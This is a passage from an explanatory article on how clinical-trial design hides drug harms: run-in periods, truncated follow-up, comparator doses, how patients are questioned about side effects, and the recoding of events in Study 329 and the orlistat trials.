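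| Trial | Entered the run-in | Left it because of adverse events | Later stopped the new drug because of them | Later stopped the comparison treatment because of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carvedilol | 1,197 | 67 (5.6%), including 7 who died | 5.7% | 7.8% (placebo) |
| Australia–New Zealand carvedilol | 442 | 27 (6%) | 14.5% | 6.3% (placebo) |
| PARADIGM-HF | 10,513 | 1,138 (10.8%), and another 96 died | 10.7% | 12.3% (enalapril) |

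After randomisation in the US trials, carvedilol looked easier to tolerate than a placebo. The abstract of the original article, *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996), says 1,094 patients were enrolled, which is the number left after the run-in. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 60 non-fatal adverse events from the run-in to the carvedilol group's total. With those events included, adverse events were 1.83 times as frequent on carvedilol as on placebo. The same method gave a relative risk of 3.9 for the Australia–New Zealand trial.

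These recalculations overstate carvedilol's harms because they put everyone who left the run-in into the carvedilol group, although some would have gone on to take the placebo. A fairer method is to follow everyone who started carvedilol. In the US trials, 5% left the run-in with non-fatal events and 5.7% of those who remained stopped later, or about 10% in all. In the other trial the total is about 20%. The run-ins hid nearly half of these withdrawals in the US trials and nearly a third in the other trial. But nobody took a placebo during the run-ins, so the illness itself may have caused some of the events, as Pablos-Méndez and colleagues acknowledge.

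It was also unclear whether carvedilol had caused the seven deaths. The drug cut deaths after randomisation from 7.8% to 3.2%, and the benefit remained when the seven were counted against it. A later trial, COPERNICUS, tested the question better by randomising 2,289 patients with severe heart failure before their first dose. *Effects of Initiating Carvedilol in Patients with Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (Krum, Roecker and colleagues, 2003) reports that 19 people died on carvedilol and 25 on placebo in the first eight weeks. The confidence interval ran from 59% fewer deaths on carvedilol to 35% more. By the end of the trial the totals were 130 and 190, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Carvedilol on Survival in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (2010). The drug probably caused few, if any, of the run-in deaths, but the trials with run-ins could not have established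 that.

PARADIGM-HF filtered its patients more thoroughly. They already had to be taking enalapril or a related drug, and they could not have a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling that these drugs can cause. Everyone then took enalapril for about two weeks and LCZ696 for about four. One in five left before randomisation, for all reasons combined. Among the rest, 19 people on LCZ696 and 10 on enalapril had angioedema, and none of them had a blocked airway.

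McMurray and colleagues defend the run-in by saying it let them compare LCZ696 with doses of enalapril that earlier trials had shown to save lives. They add that only 12% of patients left because of adverse events, and that more left on enalapril than on LCZ696 once they allowed for the shorter enalapril phase. That last comparison is less reassuring than it looks because patients took enalapril first. The two drugs share side effects such as low blood pressure, so the enalapril phase had already removed some of the people likely to react to LCZ696.

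The run-in does not seem to have exaggerated the drug's benefit. *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* (Desai, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the exclusions had not affected the benefit, according to a summary by ReachMD. Patients with low blood pressure, poor kidney function or more advanced heart failure were more likely to drop out. PARADIGM-HF is good evidence for switching a patient who tolerates enalapril to LCZ696, which is what its designers wanted to test, but it is much weaker evidence about side effects in someone who has never taken either kind of drug.

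An active run-in can even strengthen a finding of harm. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, used a portable monitor to check whether the drug had worked, and continued treatment if it had. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial copied this practice by randomising only patients whose irregular heartbeats had been suppressed in a run-in. More people died on the drugs than on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues argue that without the run-in, doctors might have blamed a poor result on patients for whom the drugs had not worked.

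### How much run-ins matter across many trials

Most run-ins use a placebo, often to find people who will not take their tablets. Defenders say that removing these people makes a drug's effect easier to see, as Clinical Correlations' *Run-in Periods* (2026) explains. In ASCEND, a mail-based trial, more than 40% of eligible people who began a placebo run-in never reached randomisation. Including them would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power", according to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*.

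This kind of run-in should also make harms easier to see. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues give a formula for the relative risk that a trial would have found without it. If a fraction *p* of people pass the run-in, and the drug would have had no effect on the rest, leaving out the run-in lowers the relative risk from *RR* to *p* × *RR* + (1 − *p*). If a drug doubles the risk of a harm in people who pass, and a third of people fail, a trial without the run-in would find a relative risk of 0.67 × 2 + 0.33 = 1.67, which is a 67% increase instead of a doubling.

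Comparisons of many trials mix run-ins that hide harms with others that expose them. The largest, *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O’Donnell and colleagues, 2022), matched 66 cardiovascular trials that had run-ins with 111 that did not. The relative risk of stopping a drug because of an adverse event was 1.22 with a run-in and 1.19 without. In the comparison groups, 12.8 people per 1,000 stopped treatment for this reason each year in trials with run-ins, against 34.9 in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 23 of the 66 trials with run-ins had an active run-in.

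Fralick, Avorn and colleagues examined 106 trials of one class of diabetes drugs in *Application and impact of run-in studies*. Serious adverse events affected 4% of patients in trials with run-ins and 3% in trials without. Only 15 of the 88 run-ins used an active drug, usually the older diabetes medicine metformin, so the study could hardly have detected whether run-ins removed patients who reacted badly to the new drug.

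*Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* (Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues, 2019) covers 35 trials of antipsychotics for people with dementia and reports slightly lower risks in trials with a run-in. The odds of sleepiness were 2.8 times as high on the drug as on placebo in those trials, and 3.5 times as high in the others. Hulshof and colleagues suggest that run-ins led researchers to underestimate side effects, but the 3.5 figure has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 10.7, and only two trials gave patients the drug under test during the run-in.

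These studies are fairly good evidence that run-ins in general do not distort the relative risk of harm by much. They provide little evidence about active run-ins, for which the carvedilol figures are more informative. Researchers could settle this for each trial if articles reported who left the run-in and why, as an article on a trial of tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug, did. Of the 632 people who entered that trial's run-in, 215 improved enough to go on to randomisation, but the article still reported that 18% of all participants had withdrawn because of adverse effects. Murphy and colleagues found that only 20 of their 66 trials clearly gave the number who left the run-in because of adverse effects. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, a separate review of 34 run-ins, nearly all in industry trials, found that 15 had no stated main purpose.

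### Short follow-up and the CLASS trial

In APPROVe, the risk of Vioxx appeared only after 18 months, so a six-month trial in the same people would probably have missed it. In VIGOR, at twice the dose, the two groups began to diverge within 30 days. How long a trial needs to last depends on the drug, the dose and the harm. Short trials cost less, bring useful drugs to patients sooner and suit a medicine that people take for a week. They are less suited to painkillers for arthritis, which many people take for years.

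The Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) lasted long enough to be useful, but the researchers published only the first six months of data. The trial tested whether celecoxib, a COX-2 painkiller sold as Celebrex, caused fewer serious stomach problems than ibuprofen or diclofenac. It enrolled 8,059 people at 386 clinics, and treatment lasted up to 15 months. The 2000 article concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers. According to a later review, *Reporting bias in medical research*, the researchers already had 12 months of data, which showed no advantage.

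One argument for the earlier cut-off is that many patients had stopped treatment, and those with stomach trouble may have left one group sooner than the other, which would make the later months hard to interpret. But the original article reported that only 57% of patients received treatment for six months, so the published results had much the same weakness. The article could have included both sets of figures and explained the reasons for trusting the first more.

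### Dose and comparison drug

Harm often rises with dose. A study of 1.4 million Californians, cited by Karha and Topol, found that people taking more than 25 mg of rofecoxib a day had about three times the odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death compared with people taking no such painkiller. A trial at 25 mg is the right test if doctors will prescribe 25 mg, but it cannot show that 50 mg is safe. Similarly, an AI model's failure in ten attempts does not show what it could do in a thousand. Low doses also protect participants. In COPERNICUS, patients began with 3.125 mg of carvedilol twice a day and worked up to 25 mg, so the reassuring early results apply when doctors start the drug in the same way.

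The dose of the comparison drug matters too. Some patients in CLASS took 800 mg of celecoxib a day, twice the dose in a later trial called CONDOR, which made any harm from celecoxib more likely to appear. But others took 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day, and high doses of such painkillers increase the risk of stomach complications. An advantage over that dose would not have shown that celecoxib was gentler than the smaller doses of ibuprofen many people take.

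If both drugs in a trial cause the same harm, comparing them can hide it. Two drugs that each cause a reaction in 5% of patients will show no difference, even if only 1% would have had the reaction on placebo. In CLASS, heart attacks were slightly more frequent on celecoxib, but the difference was not statistically significant. Karha and Topol suggest that using ibuprofen and diclofenac as the comparison drugs may have masked a risk, because they do less to stop platelets from clumping than naproxen, the comparison drug in VIGOR. Both also block COX-2, so they might share some of celecoxib's effect on the heart. Mukherjee and colleagues made the same rough comparison with placebo groups for celecoxib as for rofecoxib and found a similar result, with heart attack rates of 0.80% a year on celecoxib and 0.52% on placebo.

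Comparing a new drug with a placebo is often unethical. Enalapril had reduced the risk of death by 16% in an earlier trial of heart failure patients with mild-to-moderate symptoms, so withholding it from half the patients in PARADIGM-HF would have led to more deaths. In that trial, 3.3% of patients on LCZ696 had a marked rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, compared with 4.5% on enalapril. Doctors choosing between the two drugs need that comparison, but it does not show how often LCZ696 itself harms the kidneys, because enalapril can harm them too.

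## Experiments on how patients are asked about side effects

Blood tests can reveal kidney damage in a patient who feels well, but researchers learn about nausea, dizziness or loss of sexual desire mostly from what patients tell them. In passive ascertainment, trial staff wait for patients to bring up a problem. In active ascertainment, the counterpart of elicitation in tests of AI models, staff ask or test every patient. They can ask an open question, such as "How have you been feeling?", or go through a checklist of symptoms. Researchers often use the term "spontaneous reports" both for answers to an open question and for complaints that patients volunteer, so readers can't tell from the term whether anyone asked.

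### The experiment by Bent and colleagues

In 2006 Bent and colleagues published a randomised experiment with 214 American men with enlarged prostates. The men had joined a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy, and had just finished a run-in month in which they all unknowingly took a placebo. A computer then assigned each man to one of three written questions. Allen, Chandler and colleagues give the wording and results in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (2018), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane.

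| What the form asked about the time since the last visit | Men | Events | Men with any event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they had had "any significant medical problem" | 70 | 11 | 10 (14%) |
| Whether a medical problem had limited their usual activities for more than a day | 70 | 14 | 9 (13%) |
| Which of 53 listed symptoms they had experienced | 74 | 238 | 57 (77%) |

Men with the checklist reported 3.2 events each, 16 to 20 times as many as men with the other two forms. Study assistants knew which form each man had and helped record some answers, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Ioannidis, Mulrow and Goodman (2006) concluded in *Adverse Events*, an editorial in the same issue, that how researchers define and look for problems markedly affects how many harms patients report.

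None of the men had started taking saw palmetto, so it caused none of the 263 events. An article about this month of the trial could accurately have reported adverse events in either 14% or 77% of the men.

Forgetfulness probably explains only part of the gap, because the forms also differed in how severe a symptom had to be to count. A man who had a mild headache could truthfully answer no to both open questions and still tick "headache" on the list. Bent and colleagues did not test a neutral question such as "How have you been feeling?", which might have produced a smaller gap.

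### The Cochrane review

Allen and colleagues found 33 studies that compared ways of asking patients about side effects, most of which compared open questions with checklists. Eight of the 33 used a different group of people for each way of asking. Three of those eight compared open questions with checklists and reported the share of people with any event, as Bent and colleagues did.

| People asked | Open question or blank form | Checklist | Ratio |
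|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of a Swiss research company, form with 3 blank lines | 41% | 89% | 0.46 |
| The same company, form with 10 blank lines | 36% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Italian patients taking oxprenolol for high blood pressure | 45% | 65% | 0.70 |
| The same trial, patients taking chlorthalidone | 57% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Healthy American volunteers | 80% | 93% | 0.87 |

The review's abstract reports risk ratios of 0.12 to 0.64, which would mean that open questions found between about an eighth and two-thirds as many people with events as checklists did. But the reviewers seem to have labelled differences between percentages as ratios. Among the American volunteers, for example, the difference between 80% and 93% is about 0.12, but the ratio is 0.87. The counts in the review, including those from Bent and colleagues, give ratios from 0.17 to 0.87, so checklists found more people with events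 in every comparison, though by widely varying amounts.

Giving people more space on the form did not lead them to report more symptoms. The Swiss employees reported 88 symptoms on the form with 3 lines and 67 on the form with 10 lines. A similar number of people given a 38-item checklist reported 720. Many employees never returned their forms, so the exact figures are uncertain, but listing the symptoms clearly increased reporting.

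In the other 25 studies, the same people answered more than one type of question, usually an open question followed by a checklist. The first question may have reminded them of things to report in the second. Even so, some of the differences were very large. In a trial with 119 psychiatric patients, 7 mentioned a sexual problem when staff asked whether they had felt different since starting treatment, while 49 reported one on a rating scale that asked about sexual problems directly.

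Checklists also miss events. In one study, 78 people with diabetes kept a daily symptom diary and later filled in a checklist. When the checklist covered the previous three months, it picked up only 41% of the specific drug-related events in the diaries. None of the 33 studies had a true record of what patients had experienced, so nobody can say how many of the extra events reported on checklists were real and how many were reported only because the list suggested them.

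### Suicidal behaviour and other severe events

The low counts from open questions would matter less if those questions missed only trivial complaints. In six of the ten studies that compared the severity of events in the same patients, open questions brought out the more severe or bothersome ones. For *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) questioned patients in two malaria drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania. In South Africa an open question produced 23 adverse events, a checklist added 20, and long interviews added one more. The trial staff rated every additional event in both countries as mild and unlikely to be due to the drug. Patients said they had not mentioned events earlier because they had forgotten them, thought them unimportant or feared the consequences.

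Other studies are less reassuring. In one, 31 of 415 people with migraine ticked an event on a checklist and rated it severe, although they hadn't mentioned it in answer to an open question shortly before. In a study of a psychiatric drug's sexual side effects, about a third of the patients who described a problem in an interview had left it off a checklist. Some had been worried enough to secretly reduce their dose.

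The best evidence on a dangerous event comes from TORDIA, a publicly funded American trial of treatments for 334 adolescents whose depression had not improved on an antidepressant. For the first 181 patients, the researchers relied on spontaneous reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. After the FDA raised concerns about antidepressants, they asked the remaining 153 every week, using a standard scale. The share with a suicidal event rose from 9% to 21%, and the share who had injured themselves without meaning to die rose from 2% to 18%, according to Psychiatric News. With weekly questions, the researchers also found events sooner, after a median of two weeks instead of five. A comment in NEJM Clinician suggests that adolescents can be secretive about such thoughts and that parents often deny them.

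The researchers did not randomise patients to the two methods, so something else may have changed between the two halves of the trial. They replaced one of the drugs, paroxetine, when they changed methods, but they did so partly because of worries about its safety, so the switch is unlikely to explain an increase.

Serious events were about equally common in the two halves, at 7.3% and 8.4%. Psychiatric News concluded that spontaneous reporting picked them up effectively. That is plausible, because a hospital admission is hard to overlook, but each percentage represents only about 13 patients. The data are compatible with weekly questions finding anything from about half as many serious events to more than twice as many. Suicide attempts rose from 3.9% to 6.5%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

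The TORDIA result affects how to read the FDA's finding that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common in young people on antidepressants as in those on placebo. Brent and colleagues (Brent also led TORDIA) point out that most trials of antidepressants in young people relied on spontaneous reports. If staff missed the same share of events in both groups, the relative risk would be about right, but the trials would have underestimated the number of young people affected. Brent and colleagues suspect instead that patients on the drugs reported a larger share of their suicidal thoughts than patients on placebo did, perhaps because they had more side effects to discuss with staff. In that case, relying on spontaneous reports would have exaggerated the harm. They cite a trial that assessed every patient systematically and found no difference between two antidepressants and a placebo.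 One such trial is not enough to confirm their explanation, and TORDIA cannot be used to test it because it had no placebo group.

### Whether a checklist makes a drug's harm easier to detect

A checklist raises the count in both groups of a trial, and this can either reveal the drug's effect or bury it.

Suppose a drug gives 10% of patients a new and unpleasant symptom, which they would report however staff asked. A trial gives 300 people the drug and 300 a placebo, with the same background rates as in the experiment by Bent and colleagues. When staff ask an open question, 42 people on placebo and 68 on the drug report an adverse event. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one trial in a hundred. With a checklist, the totals are 231 and 238. The gap is smaller because most of the people harmed by the drug would have ticked something anyway, and chance alone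 would produce one at least as large in about half of all trials.

The checklist does better if the analysts compare one symptom at a time. Suppose a trial has 300 patients in each group, dizziness affects 5% of those on placebo and 15% of those on the drug, and only a fifth of dizzy patients mention it without a prompt. The checklist would record 15 cases on placebo and 45 on the drug, which is very strong evidence of a difference. The open question would record 3 and 9, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one trial in seven even if the drug didn't cause dizziness.

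In an experiment with 24 medical students, a checklist added only background symptoms, which people report whether or not they have taken a drug. Students who received pentagastrin, a drug that stimulates stomach acid, described an average of 2.1 symptoms in answer to an open question, and those who received salt water described none. Direct questions about particular symptoms raised both averages by about one, to 3.2 and 1, and left the difference between the groups almost unchanged.

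Results from larger trials conflict. In a comparison of two blood pressure drugs, patients asked with a checklist reported an average of 5.4 events on labetalol and 3.6 on propranolol, a significant difference. With an open question, the averages were 1.6 and 1.5. A placebo-controlled psychiatric trial also found a significant difference only with the checklist. But a trial of two other blood pressure drugs found significant differences only with the open question, including one in swollen ankles. The largest trial, with 5,559 patients, doesn't help resolve the conflict because the Cochrane review reports its significant result under the checklist in the text but under the open question in a table.

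An analysis of three placebo-controlled trials may explain some of the disagreement. For 22 of 29 types of event, the ratio of the drug rate to the placebo rate was higher when patients answered an open question than when they completed a checklist. Yet the checklists produced nine statistically significant differences and the open questions only five. The open questions probably picked up less noise, which made the relative risks look larger, while the checklists collected enough events to distinguish smaller relative risks from chance. Allen and colleagues concluded that they could not say which method better separates a trial's groups. The evidence supports that caution, although it suggests that checklists are most useful when analysts examine each symptom separately.

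### What each method misses

| Method | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for reports | Events that lead to hospital care | Private thoughts, mild symptoms, problems the patient does not connect with the drug |
| Open question | Bothersome events, including unexpected ones | Symptoms the patient has forgotten, considers trivial or finds embarrassing |
| Checklist | Milder symptoms on the list, and some severe ones | Symptoms that are not on the list, and some embarrassing ones that are |
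| Long interview | Problems that patients were reluctant to mention | Probably less than the others, but it takes too long for most large trials |

Because open questions and checklists have different gaps, Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health*, a summary of the review for general readers, suggests using them together. The open question should come first, to keep the list from influencing the answer. Staff should record the two sets of answers separately so that analysts can compare each set with the placebo group.

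In a study of 59 children in psychiatric care, parents reported 48 adverse events in answer to general questions, 16 more when staff asked about the known side effects of the child's drug, and another 129 when staff went through the body system by system. Doctors acted on 31% of the first set and only 15% of the last, but the last set was so large that it contained 19 of the 37 events that mattered clinically. A trial that asked only the general questions would have missed more than half of the clinically important events.

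The objection to detailed questioning is that it takes too long. In the same study, 74% of the clinicians thought this of the full review, although most parents were content with it. One checklist for people with diabetes had 252 items. *Eliciting adverse effects data* therefore also considers asking detailed questions early in a drug's development and fewer later, once researchers know more about its safety. The FDA already allows companies to argue for collecting only serious events in some late trials. This is reasonable for side effects that earlier trials measured well, but it leaves little chance of finding mild, long-lasting ones that those trials were too short to reveal.

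*Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* surveyed researchers who study malaria drugs. Of 39 trials, 12 combined general and specific questions, 10 used only specific ones and 7 used only general ones. Some researchers asked parents whether their child had had a serious side effect "from the drug". A parent who blamed the malaria for the child's vomiting would answer no, even though the trial is meant to determine what caused the vomiting.

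### When an article does not describe the questions

Suppose an article reports adverse events in 12% of patients on a new drug and 11% on placebo, and does not say how staff asked about them. The low rates suggest that staff asked an open-ended question, though this isn't certain. If the drug made 10% of patients tired and only one in ten of them mentioned it, the trial would show about the same one-point difference. Such a low reporting rate is plausible, since in one trial of blood pressure treatment, patients had mentioned only 6% of the symptoms they ticked on a checklist.

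If the rates were 79% and 77% instead, staff probably used a checklist. Readers would then need the figures for each symptom, because the overall comparison could hide an unpleasant side effect in one patient in ten. A sponsor that hopes to find no side effects can therefore benefit from asking too few questions, or from asking many and publishing only the total.

If the trial was big enough, such an article can still provide evidence against a large increase in deaths or hospital admissions, which are likely to come to light however staff ask. It provides very little evidence about symptoms that only the patient can report. A reader also cannot safely compare its 12% with the 30% that another trial found for an older drug. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) warn in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* that different ways of monitoring can make such comparisons meaningless, since the older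 drug may look worse only because its researchers asked more thoroughly.

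## Reanalyses of patient records that show how coding hides harms

Sponsors turn the problems that patients report to trial staff into counts in a table. Journal articles rarely include the notes behind these counts, but outside researchers have obtained the notes for a few trials and recounted the harms. Two of these recounts cover trials of the antidepressant paroxetine and the weight-loss drug orlistat.

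### From a patient's words to a number

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) retraced how adverse events were recorded and reported in a trial of paroxetine in adolescents. The trial's doctors wrote each event on a case report form, the set of pages that holds one patient's records. They rated the event's severity and judged whether the treatment had caused it, using a five-step scale from "unrelated" to "related" for the second judgment. The doctors' words then went into a list, and the sponsor's coders gave each entry a standard term from a dictionary that grouped terms by body system, such as the respiratory system. Analysts counted the terms in each treatment group, and the original article's authors chose which counts to print.

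The choice of term can move an event from one body system to another. The sponsor, SmithKline Beecham (now GSK), used its own dictionary, which coded "sore throat" as "pharyngitis", an inflammation. A sore throat usually is an inflammation, but drugs like paroxetine can also cause muscle spasms in the throat, which are a nervous system disorder. A reader who sees "pharyngitis" under respiratory problems has no reason to suspect spasms.

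Coders can also spread one harm over several terms. Le Noury and colleagues point out that the same restlessness might be recorded as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, hyperkinesis (excessive movement) or emotional lability (rapid changes of mood). The table shows an invented trial with 200 people in each group, where each restless patient is given one of these five terms. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least that large.

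| Term | Drug | Placebo | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 7 | 3 | About 1 in 3 |
| Anxiety | 6 | 3 | About 1 in 2 |
| Nervousness | 5 | 1 | About 1 in 5 |
| Hyperkinesis | 3 | 1 | About 3 in 5 |
| Emotional lability | 3 | 0 | About 1 in 4 |
| All five together | 24 | 8 | Less than 1 in 100 |

The drug triples the risk of restlessness, from 4% to 12%, yet no single row looks unusual. If the article lists only events that affect at least 5% of a group, as many articles do, it omits all five rows.

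Very broad categories cause the opposite problem. If another 60 people in each group had headaches and the analysts reported everything as "nervous system" events, the totals would be 84 and 68. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one trial in eight. Categories should be wide enough to collect different words for one harm and narrow enough to exclude unrelated common complaints. People can reasonably disagree about those limits, which gives a sponsor some freedom to choose them.

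### Suicidal events in Study 329

The paroxetine trial, known as Study 329, enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. They took paroxetine (sold as Paxil), an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial under an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials, which asks companies to correct misreported trials and encourages outsiders to do so if the companies decline. They found that neither drug worked better than the placebo on any outcome specified in the trial's plan.

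They also checked the trial doctors' notes on patients whom the company had coded as having "emotional lability", and many of the notes described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide attempts. The company's clinical study report and the article had both put most such events under that term. A doctor who read it in a table of side effects would probably have taken it to mean ordinary teenage moodiness.

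| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Le Noury and colleagues ran no significance tests on harms, because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests in a trial designed to measure benefit. By a rough calculation, if paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behaviour, chance would produce a gap as large as the article's (5 against 1) in about one trial in five. The figure is one in fifteen for the study report's gap (7 against 1) and one in fifty for the reanalysis's (11 against 2).

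Relabelling explains only part of the increase from 5 to 11. The reanalysis also included the period of up to 17 days in which patients reduced their dose before stopping, and the company had assigned some of those events to a later phase of the trial. Le Noury and colleagues name three cases that others might classify differently. If all three patients had been on paroxetine and their cases were excluded, the count would be 8 against 2, a difference that chance would produce in about one trial in ten. The new count therefore makes a harm considerably more likely but does not prove it. The label probably did more damage than the missing cases, since even 5 against 1 would have worried many doctors if the article had called the events suicidal.

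The article also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", as in the invented example above. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or about 1.7 times as many per patient on paroxetine. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or nearly four times as many per patient on paroxetine.

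The reanalysis also changed the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. According to the clinical study report, 11 patients on paroxetine withdrew because of adverse events during the eight weeks, six of them for "intercurrent illness", meaning an illness that happens to occur during a trial. Le Noury and colleagues raised the total only to 14, but they attributed five of those withdrawals to suicidal behaviour, which the company had not listed as a reason for any patient.

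Some events were never coded because they were not copied from the case report forms to the company's list. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 93 patients, most of whom had left the trial early, and found 23 missing events on paroxetine and 10 on placebo. These were 14% and 13% of the events on the forms, so careless copying lowered both groups' counts by about the same proportion, whereas the choice of coding terms affected the groups less equally.

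### The original authors' reply

Ten of the 2001 article's 22 authors replied in a letter to the BMJ, which had published the reanalysis. In *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) objected that the reanalysts were biased, knew which treatment patients had taken, had checked an unrepresentative third of the forms and had arbitrarily reclassified "emotional lability" as suicidal behaviour. They added that MedDRA, the dictionary used in the reanalysis, did not exist when they ran the trial, and that they had counted harms only during the eight weeks of treatment.

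Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, replied that the coders did not know which treatment each patient had received, and the 2015 paper does say that they finished coding before anyone added the drug names. They also said that "emotional lability" was the company's term, while the doctors who interviewed the adolescents had written about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Their side of the argument is stronger, because the doctors' own words were available in 1998, regardless of which coding dictionary existed then. The choice of forms also matters little for the suicidal events, because those figures came from the clinical study report, which covers every patient.

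The charge of bias has more substance. Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and lawyers suing the company over Study 329 had paid Jureidini to analyse documents. Both men declared this work. Keller and colleagues quote Jureidini telling the Chronicle of Higher Education that the team could not protect itself completely from its own biases.

Keller and colleagues also cite an FDA analysis in which Study 329 showed no significant increase in suicidal behaviour. This offers almost no reassurance, because the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 33.21, which is compatible with paroxetine more than halving the risk or multiplying it by 33. They cite a second analysis that found no significant difference, but according to Jureidini and colleagues, it relied on the counts in the 2001 article.

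In 2013, the initiative asked GSK whether it would correct the article. GSK replied that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. The company did give the reanalysts access to the case report forms, about 77,000 pages.

### Recoding by reviewers without a stake

The reanalysts of Study 329 had a stake in the answer, so recounts by other people are especially valuable. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) describe two in *Duty to Warn*. The FDA had noticed that companies coded suicidal events inconsistently, so it commissioned suicide experts from Columbia University to classify the reports from antidepressant trials in young people. The experts used one set of definitions and did not know which treatment each patient had received. Across 23 trials, the odds of a suicidal event were 1.71 times as high on an antidepressant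 as on placebo (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). GSK did a similar blinded review of its own paroxetine trials in young people and found suicidal events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo.

These reviews make it unlikely that biased recoding created the difference in Study 329. They cannot rule out that patients on the drugs told staff more, as Brent and colleagues suspect, because a blinded reviewer can only classify what somebody wrote down. In GSK's review, paroxetine and placebo did not differ on the suicide items in the depression questionnaires that patients completed with staff. Spielmans and colleagues conclude that such items are too crude to detect suicidal events, and two senior FDA officials have expressed a similar view. Someone who shares Brent's suspicion could instead take the result as a sign that the difference disappears when staff ask every patient the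 same questions.

Events can also be counted in the wrong group, including in trials without a commercial sponsor. A publicly funded American study compared fluoxetine (Prozac), talking therapy, the two combined and a placebo in 439 depressed adolescents. Its first safety article reported suicidal events in 10 patients on fluoxetine and 3 on placebo, a significant difference. A later article covered 36 weeks instead of 12 and reported 16 in the fluoxetine group and 12 in the placebo group, which was no longer a significant difference. Nine of those 12 placebo-group patients were taking an antidepressant at the time of the event, either because they had left the trial and got one elsewhere or because the placebo phase was over. A note under a table in the later article compared patients by the treatment they were actually taking, and fluoxetine again looked worse.

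The later article's main figures followed the intention-to-treat rule. That rule had revealed extra deaths in Merck's Alzheimer trials, but here it hid a difference because it still counted these nine patients in the placebo group.

### The article's status since 2025

The 2001 article remains in the scientific literature. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including an allegation that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial. The journal took no public action at the time. In *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who has represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, lists five formal requests for a retraction between 2009 and 2023.

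Murgatroyd sued the academy that owns the journal and its publisher, Elsevier, in August 2025, arguing that selling the article broke a consumer protection law. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that an article is under review, but did not specify the concerns. Peter Doshi, the BMJ editor who founded the initiative behind the reanalysis, called the notice "devoid of detail" in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*.

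A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) explains that Murgatroyd had bought the article to use in a book, not to test it as a product, and that a journal article is not a consumer good in any case. The court did not decide whether the article was accurate. Murgatroyd may file a revised complaint, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). As of early December 2026, the journal does not appear to have announced the result of its review.

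### Diarrhoea in the orlistat trials

Orlistat reduces the absorption of fat from food, and the unabsorbed fat can cause oily stools, leakage and urgent trips to the toilet. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* (Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche, 2016) examined the seven placebo-controlled trials, with 4,225 participants in total, that Roche had submitted to win approval for the drug in Europe. Schroll and colleagues obtained 8,716 pages of trial plans and clinical study reports through a freedom of information request.

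Doctors in six of the seven trials wrote "diarrhoea" for some patients, and Roche's coders changed it every time to "liquid stools". The reason given in three of the trial plans was that diarrhoea has no agreed definition. Separate terms for oily, soft and liquid stools describe orlistat's effects more precisely, but they also split diarrhoea, the complaint most patients would recognise, into smaller categories.

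A second rule applied to the new term. According to the clinical study reports, liquid stools, soft stools, fatty stools and more frequent bowel movements counted as adverse events only if the patient described them as "bothersome". Complaints outside the gut did not have to meet this condition. The plans for two trials had listed the same terms without the condition, so someone seems to have added it later. A patient's diarrhoea could therefore go uncounted if they told the doctor about it but did not call it bothersome.

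The trials also had a placebo run-in of at least four weeks, during which more than 90% of participants reported some complaint. Staff recorded only changes from a person's earlier condition, so they did not record the same complaint if it came back on orlistat.

Schroll and colleagues added up every entry in the appendix for one trial, in 322 people with type 2 diabetes, and found that Roche had counted repeated episodes once per person. The clinical study report did not explain this.

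| Way of counting | Orlistat | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with any adverse event | 96% | 94% | 1.0 |
| Events, with repeats counted once (company's total) | 1,198 | 930 | 1.3 |
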